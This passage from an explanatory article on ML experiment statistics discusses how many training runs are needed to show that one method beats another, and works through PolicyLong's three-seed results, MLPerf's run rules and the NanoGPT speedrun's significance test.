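To apply the criterion, the researcher pairs each run of A with a run of B, at random if they share no seeds or data splits, and calculates the share of pairs that A wins. She then resamples the same number of pairs many times, with replacement, and recalculates the share each time. The middle 95% of these values form the confidence interval, and A meets the criterion if the interval lies entirely above 0.5 and extends past 0.75. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs of each method, which keeps the risk of a false detection and the risk of missing a method that wins 75% of pairs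 to about 5% each. The formula behind this recommendation gives about 180 runs for a method that wins 60% of pairs and more than 700 for one that wins 55%.

A method can meet the criterion with a win rate below 0.75, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed that threshold. For example, a method that wins 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, has an interval from roughly 0.52 to 0.86 and passes.

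The main advantage of reporting the probability that a new method beats the baseline in a pair of runs is that it works for any score, whether in percentage points, perplexity or decibels. But this probability depends on the noise as well as the gain. With a test set four times as large, the standard deviation of a typical image classifier's score falls by about half, and a method that is 0.1 points better then beats the baseline in 74% of pairs instead of 63%, although neither method has changed. Papers should therefore also report the gain in its ordinary units, since 0.1 points may matter in one application and not in another.

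When a paper compares many methods, Bouthillier and colleagues advise highlighting every method that is statistically indistinguishable from the best, not only the one with the top score. They also suggest a stricter threshold as the number of methods grows, but accept that the choice of winner is partly arbitrary in a contest with hundreds of entrants.

### With only two or three runs

Many researchers cannot do nine runs, let alone 76. With three runs of each method and σ = 0.22 points, the smallest gain they can detect with 80% power is about 0.5 points if they already know σ, and nearly 0.7 if they have to estimate it from the same six runs.

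With three runs of each method, a two-sided test that doesn't assume normal scores can't reach the 5% level. If the two methods are equally good, there is a 10% chance that all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other. A one-sided test, which counts only wins by the new method, can just reach 5%. The resampling method of Bouthillier and colleagues is too lenient with so few runs. If the new method wins all three pairs, every resample contains only wins, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and the new method passes. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this kind of interval only for probabilities below 0.95.

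A researcher with a small budget can take σ from a larger published set of runs of the same baseline, if one exists for a similar set-up. If the baseline takes less compute to train than the new method, she can also run it more often. With three runs of the new method and ten of the baseline, the standard error of the gain is 0.66σ, compared with 0.82σ for three of each. Another option is to compare the methods with many seeds on a smaller network and use the few large runs to check that the gain is similar there, although a gain on a small network may not carry over.

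Reducing test noise usually takes less compute than training again. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems used to test language models. If each model answers every problem once and the analysis treats the two sets of results as unrelated, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging several answers per problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

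If the result is still unclear, the paper can say so. For example, three runs of each method with a measured spread of 0.22 points give a 95% interval of about ±0.5 points around the gain. From a reported gain of "0.3 ± 0.5 points", readers can see that the new method may be better, worse or the same, which is more useful than a bold number in a table.

### A three-seed test: PolicyLong

Three runs can be enough when the gain is large. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose training data that teaches a language model to handle long documents. Its main baseline, EntropyLong, chooses the data once, using the original model. PolicyLong chooses again at each of four stages, using the partly trained model, and adds misleading passages that resemble the useful ones. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each method and averaged the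 scores over five document lengths on RULER, a set of synthetic search and reasoning tasks.

| Seed | EntropyLong | PolicyLong | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 74.93 | 76.67 | 1.74 |
| 43 | 75.15 | 76.60 | 1.45 |
| 44 | 74.84 | 76.65 | 1.81 |

The average gain is 1.67 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 2.14. A paired t-test, which compares the average gain with the spread of the three gains, gives t = 15.1 and p ≈ 0.004.

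The p-value depends on the gains being normally distributed, which cannot be checked with only three. A test without this assumption cannot give a p-value below 0.25 for three pairs. The raw scores are more persuasive. PolicyLong's worst run beat EntropyLong's best by 1.45 points, while no two runs of the same method differed by more than 0.31. If the two methods have the same σ, we can infer from the six runs with high confidence that it is at most 0.33 points. Even at 0.33, the gain would be about six standard errors, so noise between runs almost certainly does not explain it.

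Sharing seeds did not make the comparison more precise. The standard error is 0.11 points in the paired analysis and 0.09 in an unpaired analysis of the same scores. This fits the earlier evidence that sharing seeds has little effect for deep networks.

The paper's main results also use seed 42. Jia and colleagues compared one to five stages, and several kinds of misleading passage, on the same RULER average. If they used those comparisons to choose the design, the score with seed 42 may partly reflect luck in the selection. The two new seeds are cleaner evidence, and their gains average 1.63 points, close to the 1.74 with seed 42, so any such luck was small.

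The researchers also state that repeated tests of one model are deterministic because they used temperature 0. That is not a safe assumption, because batch size can change the answers even at temperature 0. Their test is still valid, because any such noise is already in each score and therefore in the spread between seeds.

The three-seed test shows that the complete method beats EntropyLong on RULER with one model, which is a narrower claim than the paper makes. It does not show which part of the method is responsible. The comparisons of the parts appear to rest on one run each. Choosing the data again at each stage added only 0.10 points when the misleading passages were already present, which is less than EntropyLong's standard deviation between seeds. It added 0.62 points when the selection threshold also rose from stage to stage. On the longest documents of another benchmark, LongBench-v2,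 the reported gain of 2.8 points is about three of 108 questions.

### Rules that benchmarks enforce

Some benchmarks require repeated runs. MLPerf Training, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how quickly a computer system can train a network to a set quality. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters run each benchmark a fixed number of times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. The minimum number of runs depends on how much the results vary, what a run costs and how likely it is to reach the target quality. For one version, Dell Technologies lists minimums from 3 runs for a large language model to 40 for outlining structures in medical scans. For a more recent version, AMD gives instructions for ten runs of fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters.

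MLPerf submitters rewrite the reference implementation for their own hardware, so a fast result could come from a change in the method. MLPerf guards against this with reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference needs to reach the target. Dell Technologies explains that a checking program compares each submission with these points to catch any that converge faster than the reference. This is in effect an A/A comparison, because a faithful rewrite should need about as much training as the original. MLCommons also describes a correction for results that needed fewer passes through the data than the reference with the same hyperparameters. If the reference needs 40 passes and a submission happened to finish in 36, multiplying its time by 40/36 removes the advantage.

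The rules also restrict tuning. Mattson (2020) explains in slides on the benchmark's design that submitters may change only listed hyperparameters, may set them only to permitted values, and must submit the logs of all runs. This gives everyone the same choices, though apparently not the same number of trials.

MLCommons puts the uncertainty of MLPerf's averaged results at very roughly 2.5% for the image benchmarks and 5% for the others, so a 3% lead on a language benchmark could still be noise. Dropping the extreme results also hides occasional failures, since a system that is very slow in one run out of five looks the same as one that never slows down.

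In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model on eight H100 GPUs until its validation loss reaches a fixed target of 3.28 or lower. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 0.0014, the average has to be about 0.0012 below the target, and more runs allow a smaller margin. The wording of this rule dates from early 2025. In June 2026, the instructions for a related community *Leaderboard* still required statistical significance.

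The student team's May 2026 entry shows what the test covers. The team added an adjustable correction to the attention layers, which let it shorten training by 30 steps. Each row of the table gives the average and standard deviation of ten runs on the team's own machine, apparently with different seeds.

| Version | Steps | Time (seconds) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,440 | 80.40 ± 0.11 | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
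| Baseline, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 ± 0.05 | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| With the correction | 1,410 | 79.85 ± 0.21 | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

djdumpling reports p ≈ 0.0014 for the improvement in loss over the baseline. The figures don't support this, since the difference of 0.00076 is only about 1.3 standard errors. The p-value does fit a test of the new version against the 3.28 target, which is the one the rules require. The best evidence for the correction is the comparison with the shortened baseline, where both versions train for the same number of steps. That difference is 0.0045, or about ten standard errors. The saving of 0.55 seconds is also far outside the noise.

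The same data show why a fixed target matters. Ten runs of the baseline on the team's machine would not have passed the speedrun's test, because their average loss was only 1.3 standard errors below 3.28. If contestants had to beat the previous record's loss instead, one lucky record would make every later attempt harder. A fixed target does not correct for the number of attempts, though. The team tried a couple of dozen ideas, and if 24 versions all had a true average loss of exactly 3.28, at least one would pass at p < 0.01 about a fifth of the time.

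OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a similar contest, combines a significance test with a minimum gain. According to a guide on Mintlify, a new record must lower the loss by at least 0.005 and reach p < 0.01, unless it only makes the software faster.

The evidence that such significance rules work is indirect, because nobody appears to have compared similar contests with and without them. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI progress, counts 77 speedrun records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Noise cannot produce a 31-fold speed-up, so many of the records must be real, but this does not show that every small one is. Some of the ideas also worked elsewhere. For example, the developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimiser from the third record.

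Conferences rely more on disclosure. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, has used a reproducibility checklist since 2019. Authors now state whether they report error bars, what the error bars measure and how much compute the experiments used. They may answer no and give a reason, so reviewers can use the checklist to notice missing repeats, but it doesn't require any. Some conferences also have committees that run the submitted code, which can reveal missing files and false descriptions. But a reviewer who runs each method once gets only one noisy comparison, and if the code is deterministic, she may only reproduce a result that came from a lucky seed. Speedrun entries get more useful code review because each record comes with a public list of code changes and logs from repeated runs.

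### What the authors of a baseline should publish

Later researchers can plan a fair comparison only if they know how the baseline behaves. Benchmarks already publish much of what they need. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* lists the system, processors and accelerators for each result, with links to the details and the code. Publishing every run is feasible even for very large experiments. Prime Intellect, an AI company, released about 10,000 run logs from AI agents that worked on the speedrun. For an ordinary baseline, a short file would be enough:

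- The score of every final run, including failures, with its seed. Readers can then calculate σ themselves and see whether a few bad runs pull down the average.
- The type and number of GPUs, and the batch size on each.
- The versions of the libraries, drivers and test code.
- Any operations known to be non-deterministic, including custom kernels, and the spread that remains when every seed is fixed.
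- The number of tuning trials, the values tried and the data used to choose among them, so that others can give their own method the same budget.
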